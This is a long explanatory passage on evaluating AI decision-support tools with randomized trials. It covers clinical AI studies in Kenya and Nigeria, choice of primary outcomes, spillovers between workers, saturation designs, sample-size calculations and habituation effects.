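Results were better on the process measures. The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on these ratings rather than on the primary outcome.

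However, the researchers found little improvement when they checked specific decisions. Officers used antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the AI and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They diagnosed high blood pressure in adults and malnutrition in young children about equally often in both groups. They classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes with the AI (50% compared with 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI had already identified some of these patients as diabetic, but officers could also have overlooked people at risk. A process measure like this is hard to interpret without knowing which patients were actually ill.

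### Why patients did not measurably benefit

One explanation is that treatment failure was too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. The trial enrolled enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval just excludes an effect that large, but a smaller one is quite possible. The best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

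Reducing errors may prevent few failures, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. As an invented example, suppose that one in 50 treatment errors causes a failure. The 2025 ratings imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, so the failure rate would fall from 20 per 1,000 to about 18.6. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

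The follow-up may also have been too short. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed by NPR, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart problem. Njeri said that without the alert, the child would have gone home. He might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and a 14-day outcome would then have missed the benefit. Two weeks is also too short to capture most of the damage from high blood pressure, which happens over years.

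Other explanations concern the comparison group. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so there may have been less to improve than elsewhere. Some officers in the control group may also have used AI Consult during the rollout and remembered what they learned from it.

The AI may have improved the notes more than the care. By the end of the 2025 study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An adviser that prompts clinicians for missing details will produce fuller notes, and physicians may rate those notes more highly even if patients get the same drugs. Fuller notes are probably not the whole explanation, because the raters in 2025 also saw fewer wrong prescriptions with the tool. But the trial's checks on specific decisions showed no sign of a large change in care.

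The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but that is not evidence that the benefit exists. Neither Kenyan study can show how much of the improvement in ratings reflects better care, because the raters knew only what the clinician had written down. Someone else would have to examine the same patients to find out.

### Three judgements of the same care plans

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient first and drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker revised it. The study therefore had two plans for every patient, one written without AI and one with it. For ethical reasons, neither plan was used to treat the patient. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment.

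The study covered 660 visits and 21 health workers. After each visit, the on-site physician rated both plans without being told which was which. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. For 59 patients, academic physicians who had never met them rated the plans from the written records.

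The AI adviser was a success if judged by whether health workers used its advice and what they thought of it. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of visits they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care.

The on-site physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI reduced that share by about one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of plans that lacked a needed medication fell by 2.5 points, from 38%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

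The laboratory results were also mixed. With AI advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of these conditions. Of 27 additional anaemia tests, only one was positive. The revised plans also omitted one positive malaria test because a health worker misunderstood the AI's advice. The AI had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

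The academic reviewers, by contrast, clearly preferred the plans written with AI. The table compares their ratings with those of the on-site physicians for the same 59 patients.

| Change with AI advice, in percentage points | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans containing an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
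| How much more often the AI-assisted plan was the less harmful one | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All four changes are statistically significant in the reviewers' ratings, but none is in the physicians' ratings. With only 59 patients, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers picked these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The table is therefore useful for comparing the two groups of raters, but it does not show how well the AI did for a typical patient.

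Much of the disagreement seems to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers thought this more valuable than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have better understood the long-term risk, but the on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. Abaluck and colleagues could not determine which group was right.

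The AI recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. By GPT-5's classification, 53% of these would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. A high rate of agreement with this AI would therefore not have shown that decisions were good.

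The design lacked a group of health workers who revised their plans without AI. Some of the improvement could therefore come simply from taking a second look. But that would make the AI look more helpful than it was, so it cannot explain why the physicians and the tests found so little benefit.

### What this means for chart review

The Nigerian reviewers had more information than most, because they could also read the on-site physician's notes and the test results. The raters in Korom and colleagues' study had only the clinician's own record. If a clinician never asks about chest pain, a rater reading that record will not know that the patient had any. The AI reads the same record, so it lacks that information too. It can make the diagnosis fit the recorded symptoms better even if the most important one is missing.

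A trial is likely to overstate the benefit of an AI adviser if the AI comments on people's written work and experts then judge that work. Keeping the experts unaware of who had the AI stops their opinions about AI from influencing the ratings, but it does not solve this problem because the work still differs in length and detail.

The error reductions in Kenya are still good evidence that the written diagnoses and plans improved. To find out whether the care improved too, a trial can have a second clinician examine a random sample of the patients, or test a sample for common conditions regardless of what the first clinician ordered. Outside medicine, an agency could send a second caseworker to interview some of the same clients. These checks are expensive, but a few hundred cases may be enough to show whether the ratings can be trusted.

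Disagreement between raters is a separate problem. When two physicians in the 2025 study rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. This random disagreement does not favour either group, but it makes real differences between them harder to detect.

### Choosing the primary outcome

Suppose a city wants to test an AI that advises caseworkers on which families should get emergency help with rent. It could count how often caseworkers follow the advice, have supervisors rate the files, or ask the caseworkers what they think. These measures are all worth recording because they can help explain a result, but the primary outcome has to meet stricter conditions.

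The outcome should be close to the goal. The city can start by writing down what the help is for, presumably to keep families in their homes, and then choose the nearest result it can measure in time, such as eviction within six months. In stock ordering, profit is closer to the goal than forecast accuracy. Sometimes the result closest to the goal takes too long to measure. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, gives the example of cancers that appear between two rounds of breast screening, which can take years to count. A trial then needs an earlier result with an established link to the goal. For high blood pressure, this could be the patient's blood pressure after six months, which is a better measure than whether the note mentions the condition.

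An outcome can measure what happens to the person affected by a decision without showing whether the decision was good. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). The patients who received inappropriate medication may have been satisfied because they got the drugs they wanted. If a trial treated seeking care elsewhere as a sign of bad decisions, unnecessary prescriptions could make decisions look better.

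The people who collect and judge the outcome should not know who had the AI. The city could have outside staff look up evictions from a list of names that omits the caseworkers. Where the outcome requires judgement, researchers should also check whether raters can guess who had the AI. When physicians in Nigeria guessed which plan was AI-assisted, they were right 58% of the time, and they gave better ratings to plans they believed were AI-assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. Physicians also tended to judge the first plan they saw more harshly. Because a software error initially showed them the plan without AI first every time, Abaluck and colleagues excluded 169 early visits from the analyses of these ratings.

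The outcome should be measured independently of the AI being tested. Penda's "left in red" rate is not independent, because the AI both raises the alert and determines whether the clinician has resolved it. Using another AI as the judge can cause a similar problem. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the notes, the models' ratings showed 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. One possible reason, which the researchers raise, is that clinicians had learned to write notes that language models rate favorably. A more capable model may still have this problem if its ratings reward the same features as the adviser's advice.

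The outcome also should not be something the decision itself produces. If the AI leads caseworkers to approve more applications, the number of families helped will rise even if the extra money goes to families who were in no danger of eviction. The city should count evictions among all applicants, approved or rejected, using court records that exist whatever the caseworker decided. Hospital records can serve the same purpose in medicine. The Kenyan trial only partly met this condition, because its definition of treatment failure included inappropriate prescriptions as well as what happened to patients.

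Finally, researchers should fix the outcome before they see any results. In March 2025, before enrolment began, PATH announced in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) that the Kenyan trial would follow up patients on days 3 and 14 and look for unresolved problems and emergency care. Without this commitment, researchers could have presented the trial as a success by choosing the ratings of the notes or spending on antibiotics, which fell by about 15 cents per patient, or as a warning by choosing the number of people identified as at risk of diabetes. If an AI has no effect on any of 20 independent measures, on average one will still look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

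The commitment should cover the outcome, the length of follow-up and the method of analysis. In the Kenyan trial, the choice between raw and adjusted figures changed whether the AI appeared to increase or reduce treatment failures.

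## Choosing what to randomize and handling spillovers between people

Once the city has chosen its outcome, it has to choose the unit of randomization, which is what it assigns by chance. It could randomize applications for rent help, showing the AI's advice on some and hiding it on others. It could also give the adviser to some caseworkers, teams or offices, or switch it on and off for the whole department from week to week. The city can measure the outcome on a different unit from the one it randomizes. Wang and Baiocchi give the example of an alert that is shown to a physician but meant to help the patient. Similarly, the city could randomize caseworkers and count evictions among families.

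The choice of what to randomize affects how many cases the trial needs and which spillovers can distort the result. A spillover is an effect of the adviser on cases or people assigned not to have it.

| Unit | What the comparison estimates | Spillovers that can distort it | Cost in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Effect of advice on one case, for someone who gets it on other cases too | Between one person's cases, between colleagues, and between cases competing for resources | Lowest |
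| Worker | Effect of giving one person the adviser when only some colleagues have it | Between colleagues, and between cases competing for a shared budget | Higher, and depends heavily on the number of workers |
| Team | Effect of a whole team having it | Between teams that talk, or share a budget or customers | Higher still |
| Site | Effect of a whole office or area having it | Only those that cross the site's boundary | Usually the highest, because sites are few |
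| Time block | Effect of everyone having it for a period | From one period to the next, through lessons learned and unfinished work | Depends on the number of blocks |

Randomizing cases requires a smaller sample because every caseworker works both with and without advice, so differences in skill between caseworkers largely cancel out. But a caseworker can apply lessons from the advised cases to the others, as the judge in Dane County could.

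Larger units keep more of the spillovers within one arm, but there are fewer of them to compare. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a Japanese platform for one-off shifts changed how it recommended jobs in one prefecture and used another as the control. With smaller areas, people near a boundary could have seen jobs under both sets of rules. The platform's records showed little activity across the border between the two prefectures, Aomori and Iwate, so spillovers were probably small. But anything else that changed in only one prefecture during the trial would look like an effect of the recommendations. The paper therefore presents its estimates as evidence about this one rollout.

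A few sites may not be enough to distinguish the adviser's effect from chance. If an organization gives the adviser to three of six offices at random, there are only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if those three offices all did better than the other three, a split that extreme, in either direction, would occur one time in ten if the adviser had no effect. With four of eight offices, the chance is one in 35.

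Even a well-run trial that randomizes individual workers can fail to estimate what an organization wants to know. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Access reduced the time they spent on email by 1.3 hours a week but did not significantly change their time in meetings. People can change how they handle email on their own, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and for the median worker, only about 12% of close coworkers had the tool. The trial therefore shows what happens when a few people in a team get the assistant. Meetings might change more if everyone had it.

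### The no-interference assumption

The usual comparison of people with and without an adviser assumes no interference, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on their own assignment. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) provides a convenient notation for cases where this is false. Let Y(1, *p*) be the average outcome of people with the adviser in a group where a share *p* of people have it, and Y(0, *p*) the average outcome of those without it in the same group.

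A trial that randomizes people within groups estimates Y(1, *p*) − Y(0, *p*), the difference in outcomes between having and not having the adviser when a share *p* of the group has it. An organization deciding whether to launch the adviser for everyone wants to know Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the difference between everyone having it and no one having it. Without interference, *p* makes no difference, so the two are equal. With interference, the first can be larger or smaller than the second, or have the opposite sign.

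Most methods for handling spillovers assume that they occur within groups but not between them, which is called partial interference. What counts as a group depends on the setting. Wang and Baiocchi treat each decision-maker as a separate group, so their method allows for spillovers between one person's cases but not between colleagues.

### Colleagues pass on what the AI taught them

Suppose the adviser keeps pointing out that a certain court notice usually leads to eviction within weeks. Caseworkers who have the adviser mention this at lunch, and colleagues without it start looking for the notice too. The control group improves, so the trial understates the adviser's benefit. If the lesson is wrong, the control group gets worse and the trial understates the harm. In both cases, the estimated effect is biased towards zero. Both Kenyan trials of AI Consult were at risk of this bias because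 they randomized clinicians who worked in the same clinics.

If this kind of spillover is happening, caseworkers without the adviser should improve after the launch, especially on applications with the court notice, and more so if many of their colleagues have the adviser. But they could also improve because of new training or easier cases, so it is better to compare them with caseworkers in teams where nobody has the adviser.

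People in the control group may also use AI on their own. Some of the control workers in Dillon and colleagues' trial obtained Copilot licenses, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned use of AI models among the main threats to such trials. Usage logs can reveal borrowed accounts, but not a caseworker who consults ChatGPT on a private phone. If such use is common, the trial estimates how much the official adviser adds to what staff already use, not the effect of AI advice compared with none. That may still be the right comparison for a purchasing decision.

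Being in the control group can change behaviour even if no knowledge spreads. Caseworkers who want to prove they don't need an AI may work harder, which makes the adviser look less useful. Others may resent being left out and put in less effort, which makes it look more useful.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested for spillovers through physicians at a large public hospital in China. The adviser was a chatbot that patients could consult before an appointment. It usually warned about the risks of medication but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. The researchers first randomly divided the physicians into an exposed and an unexposed group. They then offered the chatbot to a random half of the exposed physicians' patients and to none of the unexposed physicians' patients.

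Among patients of the same physicians, the offer reduced the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Chen and colleagues found no difference between how exposed physicians treated their patients who did not have the chatbot and how unexposed physicians treated theirs. A difference would have appeared if physicians had changed their general habits.

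This supports the main comparison, but only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. About one in twelve of an exposed physician's patients had therefore consulted it, which may be too few to change the physician's habits. Physicians might respond differently if most of their patients arrived with advice from an AI, or if the AI advised physicians directly.

### Cases compete for a fixed number of places

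Many decisions allocate something scarce, such as inspections, loans or staff hours. In a hypothetical city, inspectors can visit 100 restaurants a month. Without AI, they make 50 visits in each of two random halves of the city's restaurants and find 20 violations in each half. The city then gives them AI risk scores for one half. They make 65 visits there and find 32 violations. They make the other 35 visits in the half without scores and find 14.

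Comparing the two halves suggests that the scores helped inspectors find 18 more violations. The real increase is 6, from 40 to 46. The rest of the apparent benefit comes from inspectors moving visits from the half without scores to the half with them, which lowered the count in the first and raised it in the second. Even the increase of 6 may not hold after a full launch, because there would be no half without scores to take visits from.

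Baird and colleagues call such effects diversionary. In their most extreme example, a job-training programme helps participants get jobs that others would otherwise have had, so participants do better than the people left out but total employment does not change. An organization can detect diversion by checking whether the control group's outcomes get worse after the launch, or are worse than those of similar cases in places without the adviser. It should also count the total for both groups, because a fixed total with a large difference between the groups is a strong sign of diversion. It should count the harm that loans or inspections are supposed to prevent as well as the number of them, because the same number of rent grants could prevent more evictions if the AI directed them to the right families.

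A trial's design can create a shortage of people to deliver the treatment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) summarizes work by Boutilier and colleagues on treatments delivered by people with limited time. The measured effect depends partly on how many of these people the trial recruits and how many cases it assigns to treatment. For example, an adviser that flags families for home visits may appear useless in a trial with too few caseworkers to make the visits.

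A worker's attention is limited too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a trial with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI that handled eligible customer chats, and they continued to handle all other chats themselves. Comparing these other chats between the treatment and control groups can show whether supervising the AI leaves workers with less or more attention for the rest of their work, which measuring only the eligible chats would miss.

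### Customers and competitors react

Spillovers can also pass through people who have never heard of the adviser. Nakamura (2023), in *Information and Communication Technologies and Online Platforms in Developing Economies*, describes an experiment on PakWheels, a Pakistani website for used cars. Some sellers privately received an estimate of their car's sale price. They set asking prices closer to the estimate and advertised less. Competing sellers who had not received an estimate then got more page views and became more likely to sell.

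Simply comparing recipients with other sellers would therefore understate how much the estimates helped recipients sell a car. Even if the estimates had no effect on recipients' own chances of a sale, recipients would appear to do worse than the other sellers, whose chances had improved. Nakamura and co-authors designed the experiment to measure both the direct effect and the spillovers.

The bias can also go the other way. If one shop cuts its prices on an AI adviser's recommendation and 100 customers switch to it from a shop without the adviser, the difference in customer numbers between the shops grows by 200. The total is unchanged, so a company that owns both shops has gained no customers.

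To find such reactions, researchers can compare untreated products or sellers in markets with the adviser to similar ones in markets without it. The difference should be largest for close substitutes, such as cars of the same model and age. Randomizing whole markets prevents most of the bias, but the number of markets limits the trial, as it did for the Japanese platform.

### An experiment on who works with whom

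Some trials measure relationships between colleagues as the outcome. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, ran a field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some employees received an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge, while the others worked as usual. After three months, the researchers compared how many colleagues each person collaborated and shared knowledge with.

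In HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, employees with the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gained an average of 7.8 collaboration contacts, compared with 1.1 in the control group. They gained 5.2 contacts for sharing knowledge, compared with 0.8. Technical specialists became more sought-after as sources of knowledge than sales staff, while the number of projects handled increased more among sales staff.

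These differences are large, but the assumption of no interference is especially doubtful here because every contact involves two people. If someone with the assistant starts consulting a colleague without it, both gain a contact. Some of the control group's increase of 1.1 could then be an effect of the AI, and the comparison would understate how many contacts the assistant created. If people with the assistant instead consulted each other more and the control group less, the control group would have lost contacts, and the comparison would overstate the benefit.

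The abstract only compares employees with and without the assistant and does not report a separate effect on untreated colleagues, so it is unclear which of these happened. According to HCL Review, maps of the network showed a denser core among employees with the assistant and little change in the control group. This suggests that many of the new contacts were between people who both had the assistant.

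The two versions of the abstract also differ on the unit of randomization. The earlier one, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, describes "randomly assigning 42 teams", whereas the revised one describes "randomly assigning members of 42 teams". If whole teams were the unit, nobody in the control group had a teammate with the assistant, so spillovers could come only from other teams. The study would also have only 42 independent units, so its result would be less certain than the number of employees suggests. If individuals were the unit, many people in the control group probably had teammates with the assistant.

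The experiment is good evidence that an AI assistant can change who works with whom, so researchers who randomize by worker within a firm can't assume there are no spillovers. It does not show whether the extra contacts led to better decisions.

### Varying the share of a team that has the adviser

A saturation design can measure spillovers between colleagues as well as the benefit to those who have the adviser. It first randomizes what share of each team gets the adviser (the team's saturation), then which members get it.

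Suppose a city has many teams of six caseworkers. Nobody gets the adviser in a third of the teams, two people get it in another third, and four people get it in the rest. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) also includes an example with saturations of one-third and two-thirds. The table shows invented results for the percentage of decisions that are correct.

| Caseworkers with the adviser | Correct without it | Correct with it | Team average |
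|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 80% | – | 80% |
| 2 of 6 | 81% | 86% | 82.7% |
| 4 of 6 | 83% | 87% | 85.7% |

In teams of six where four people have the adviser, those four do 4 points better than the two without it (87% compared with 83%). This is the direct effect of having access when three of one's five colleagues also have it. The two without it do 3 points better than people in teams without AI, which is the spillover. Someone with the adviser therefore does 7 points better than someone in a team without AI.

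The effect on the whole team is the average of the gains for people with and without the adviser, weighted by their shares of the team: ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 3 = 5.7 points. A trial that randomized people only within these teams would have measured the 4-point difference between the two groups and missed almost a third of the benefit. If cases had been competing for a fixed number of places, the colleagues without the adviser would have fallen below 80%, and the same trial would have overstated the benefit.

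The direct effect is smaller when more colleagues have the adviser (4 points compared with 5), because people without it already learn much of the same material from those colleagues. The team average keeps rising as the adviser spreads, but a city that looked only at the direct effect might conclude that the adviser becomes less useful. To estimate the effect of a full launch, the city should also give the adviser to everyone in some teams, so that it doesn't have to extrapolate from teams where two-thirds of people have it.

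The share of coworkers who have the tool has to be random. Dillon and colleagues also compared workers by how many of their coworkers had Copilot and found no significant differences in its effect, but the firms had not assigned these shares at random. Even in the half of the sample with higher shares, an average of only 37% of coworkers had Copilot, and the researchers caution that the design may have been unable to detect effects on teams.

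Chen and colleagues' hospital trial used the simplest version of this design, with saturations of 0% and 50%. It could detect a spillover to patients without the chatbot, but it couldn't measure how that spillover would change as more patients used it. That takes at least two saturations between 0% and 100%. According to Baird and colleagues, the most precise choice is about 15% and 85% if outcomes within a team are unrelated, and the two should be further apart if outcomes are correlated. In teams of six, that means giving the adviser to one person or to five.

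Varying the shares gives additional information, but Baird and colleagues show that it also makes the estimate of the average effect less precise. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides sample-size formulas for such trials and examines how much precision they lose if there turns out to be no spillover. A saturation design is therefore most useful when spillovers are likely and their size would affect the decision to launch.

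### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a harm occurs in 2% of cases and an organization wants to be able to detect a fall to 1.5%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real. If each case is independent, the number needed in each arm is

*n* = (z₁ + z₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.02, *p*₂ is 0.015, z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 cases per arm. Rare harms need such large trials because the denominator is small.

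If the organization randomizes workers, cases handled by the same worker are not independent, because some workers are more careful than others or see riskier clients. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between workers. With *m* cases per worker, the required sample grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

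With 94 cases per worker and an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93. The trial then needs about 20,800 cases and 222 workers per arm. The Kenyan trial that measured treatment failure also had about 94 patients per clinician, but only 103 clinicians in total.

If the correlation is 0.03 instead of the assumed 0.01, the requirement rises from 20,800 to about 40,900 cases per arm. An organization can estimate the correlation from its past records before the trial. It may also want stronger evidence than the usual 5% level provides. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement to about 35,300 cases per arm even if the correlation is 0.01.

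Collecting more cases from the same workers adds less and less information. However many cases they handle, *k* workers can't provide more information than *k*/ρ independent cases, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. If ρ is 0.01, an arm with fewer than 108 workers can't match 10,800 independent cases even if the trial runs for years. The Alibaba trial had 680,676 chats from 647 workers, or about 1,050 each. If its ρ were also 0.01, these chats would provide about as much information as 59,000 independent ones.

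Randomizing teams usually requires even more cases. If each team has ten workers with 94 cases each, and the correlation between cases in the same team averages 0.005, the design effect is 1 + 939 × 0.005, or about 5.7. Each arm then needs about 61,500 cases from 66 teams, three times as many cases as in the trial that randomizes workers.

However, the trial by worker needs fewer cases than the trial by team only if spillovers are small. If workers with the adviser pass on enough of what they learn to give the control group half the benefit, the control group's rate of harm falls from 2% to 1.75%. The trial then has to detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.5, which takes about 77,500 cases per arm. That is more than the trial by team needs, and the trial by worker would still measure only half of the adviser's benefit.

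## Measuring effects that change with repeated use

Spillovers can also happen from one case to the next within one person's work. A caseworker may use the AI's advice differently after reading it a hundred times than on the first day. After a run of good advice, the caseworker may stop checking and accept whatever the AI recommends. Frequent false alarms can instead cause alert fatigue, in which people dismiss every warning, including the correct ones. With experience, people may also learn which cases the AI tends to get wrong.

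Effects that change with repeated use are hard to measure in trials that randomize case by case. If the city shows the advice on a random half of applications, each caseworker gets only half as much experience with the AI as they would after a full launch. The habits they pick up from the AI can also affect how they decide the applications without advice.

### Three models of how a judge responds to advice

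In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu model a judge who sees an AI's recommendation in some cases but not others. The judge's responsiveness is the probability of following a recommendation that differs from what the judge would have decided alone. Earlier studies mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait, but in these models it depends on the judge's previous cases, and therefore on the design of the trial.

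| Model | What changes the judge's responsiveness | Error if a trial shows advice in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | Rises with the share of earlier cases that came with advice | Understates the effect on decisions |
| Capacity constraint | Falls with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a high-risk warning | Overstates it |
| Low trust | Falls with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw advice that proved wrong | Overstates it |

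In all three, the judge's decision in the fortieth case depends on whether the judge saw advice in the first 39, which violates the assumption of no interference between cases.

Suppose that in 20% of cases the AI recommends cash bail for someone the judge would have released, and that it never does the reverse. Under the treatment exposure model, the judge might follow 30% of these recommendations at first and up to 70% as advice becomes routine. If the judge sees advice in half the cases, he eventually follows 50% of them, and the advice raises the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points in the cases where he sees it. If he sees advice in every case, he follows 70%, and the increase is 14 points. A trial that provides advice in half the cases therefore underestimates the effect of providing it in every case by 4 points.

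Under the capacity constraint model, the judge can act on only a limited number of warnings. Suppose the AI flags half of all cases, and the share of recommendations the judge follows starts at 60% and falls by 0.2 points for each percentage point of cases with a visible warning. If the trial hides half the advice, the judge sees warnings in 25% of cases and follows 55% of the recommendations, which raises cash bail by 11 points. After a full launch, the judge sees warnings in 50% of cases and follows 50% of the recommendations, which raises cash bail by 10 points.

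The low trust model works the same way, with mistakes in place of warnings. It assumes that the judge reacts to mistakes as a share of *all* cases, so hiding half the advice halves the damage to trust. But a judge who counts mistakes as a share of the advice seen, and concludes that the tool is wrong three times in ten, would reach the same opinion with advice in half the cases, only more slowly. The model also assumes that the judge soon learns whether the advice was wrong, which often isn't possible in a bail court.

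Raji and Liu applied the models to data from the Dane County trial, replacing its one judge with two or three simulated ones. Concentrating the advice on some judges, instead of spreading it evenly, changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges were built to follow the models, so the result shows how large the error could be but is not evidence of how real judges behave.

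The paper also raises a more serious doubt about the earlier finding of no spillovers in Dane County. The test behind that finding looked for effects of the *order* in which the judge saw cases with and without advice, while keeping the overall share of cases with advice fixed. If the judge's responsiveness depends on that share, it soon settles at a constant level, and reordering the cases can't detect the effect.

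### Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects

These models concern what people decide. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects on the outcomes of those decisions. Let Y*ₜ*(past, now) be the average outcome of case *t*, where *past* is 1 if the person had advice on every earlier case and 0 if on none, and *now* is 1 if the person has advice on this case and 0 if not.

In an invented example, caseworkers are right 80% of the time without advice. Advice adds 6 points when someone first receives it, but people who have had it on every earlier case lose 4 of those points. At the hundredth case, accuracy would be:

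| | No advice now | Advice now |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on earlier cases | Y(0, 0) = 80% | Y(0, 1) = 86% |
| Advice on every earlier case | Y(1, 0) = 80% | Y(1, 1) = 82% |

The four effects are differences between these cells.

| Effect | What it compares | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τ*ₜ* | Advice on every case so far with advice on none | Y*ₜ*(1, 1) − Y*ₜ*(0, 0) | +2 |
| Immediate, δ*ₜ* | Advice for the first time now with no advice ever | Y*ₜ*(0, 1) − Y*ₜ*(0, 0) | +6 |
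| Habituation, Δ*ₜ* | Advice on every case so far with advice for the first time now | Y*ₜ*(1, 1) − Y*ₜ*(0, 1) | −4 |
| Skilling, λ*ₜ* | Losing the advice now, after having it on every earlier case, with no advice ever | Y*ₜ*(1, 0) − Y*ₜ*(0, 0) | 0 |

The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect, because Y*ₜ*(0, 1) cancels out:

δ*ₜ* + Δ*ₜ* = τ*ₜ*, or here 6 − 4 = 2

Now suppose the loss from habituation is proportional to the share of earlier cases that came with advice. A trial that gives advice on a random half of cases then produces half the loss, or 2 points. Accuracy in the trial is 84% with advice and 80% without, so the trial measures a benefit of 4 points, but the benefit after a full launch is 2 points.

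If a share *p* of cases has advice, such a trial estimates δ + *p*Δ instead of δ + Δ. Giving advice on 90% of cases would lower the estimate to 2.4 points, close to the true effect, but only 10% of cases would be left without advice for comparison.

A negative skilling effect makes the error worse. Suppose that constant use of the adviser lowers people's unaided accuracy from 80% to 76%, and that use on half the cases lowers it to 78%. The trial then compares 84% accuracy with the adviser to 78% without it. The measured benefit is 6 points, three times the real one, partly because using the adviser has lowered people's accuracy on the control cases.

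A trial randomized by case can overstate or understate an AI adviser's benefit, depending on how people's behaviour changes with use. Two of the three patterns that Wang and Baiocchi analyse show this. If people learn to tell good advice from bad, the benefit grows with use and the trial understates it. If they develop alert fatigue, the trial overstates it. Among AIs that are right more than half the time, the overstatement is largest for one that is right 75% of the time. This is because a more accurate AI makes fewer of the mistakes that lead people to ignore it, and people lose less by ignoring a less accurate one.

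The third pattern is growing deference. In the model, deferring more to an AI that is right more than half the time improves decisions, so the trial understates the benefit. But this result depends on the assumption that people are no more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice. Someone who is good at catching the AI's mistakes could make worse decisions by deferring more.

### What the separate effects are useful for

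An adviser with a global effect of +2 may need very different treatment depending on the immediate and habituation effects that make up that figure. If the immediate effect is −3 and habituation adds 5, people make worse decisions while they learn to use the tool. The organization should let them practise on old cases before using it on new ones. If the immediate effect is +6 and habituation removes 4, the tool is good but people use it badly after a while. Refresher training might help, or showing advice only in cases where it is most likely to improve the decision. The effects don't show whether people have become too trusting or have stopped listening, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews.

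The distinction also prevents a common misreading of results over time. Say an adviser's benefit falls from 6 points in January to 2 in June. Caseworkers may have grown careless with the advice, or they may have become more experienced and need it less. To find out which, the city can give the adviser to some caseworkers for the first time in June. If it helps them by 6 points, habituation explains the fall. If it helps them by only 2 points, the fall has another cause, such as greater experience or a change in the applications.

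### Starting and stopping the adviser at different times

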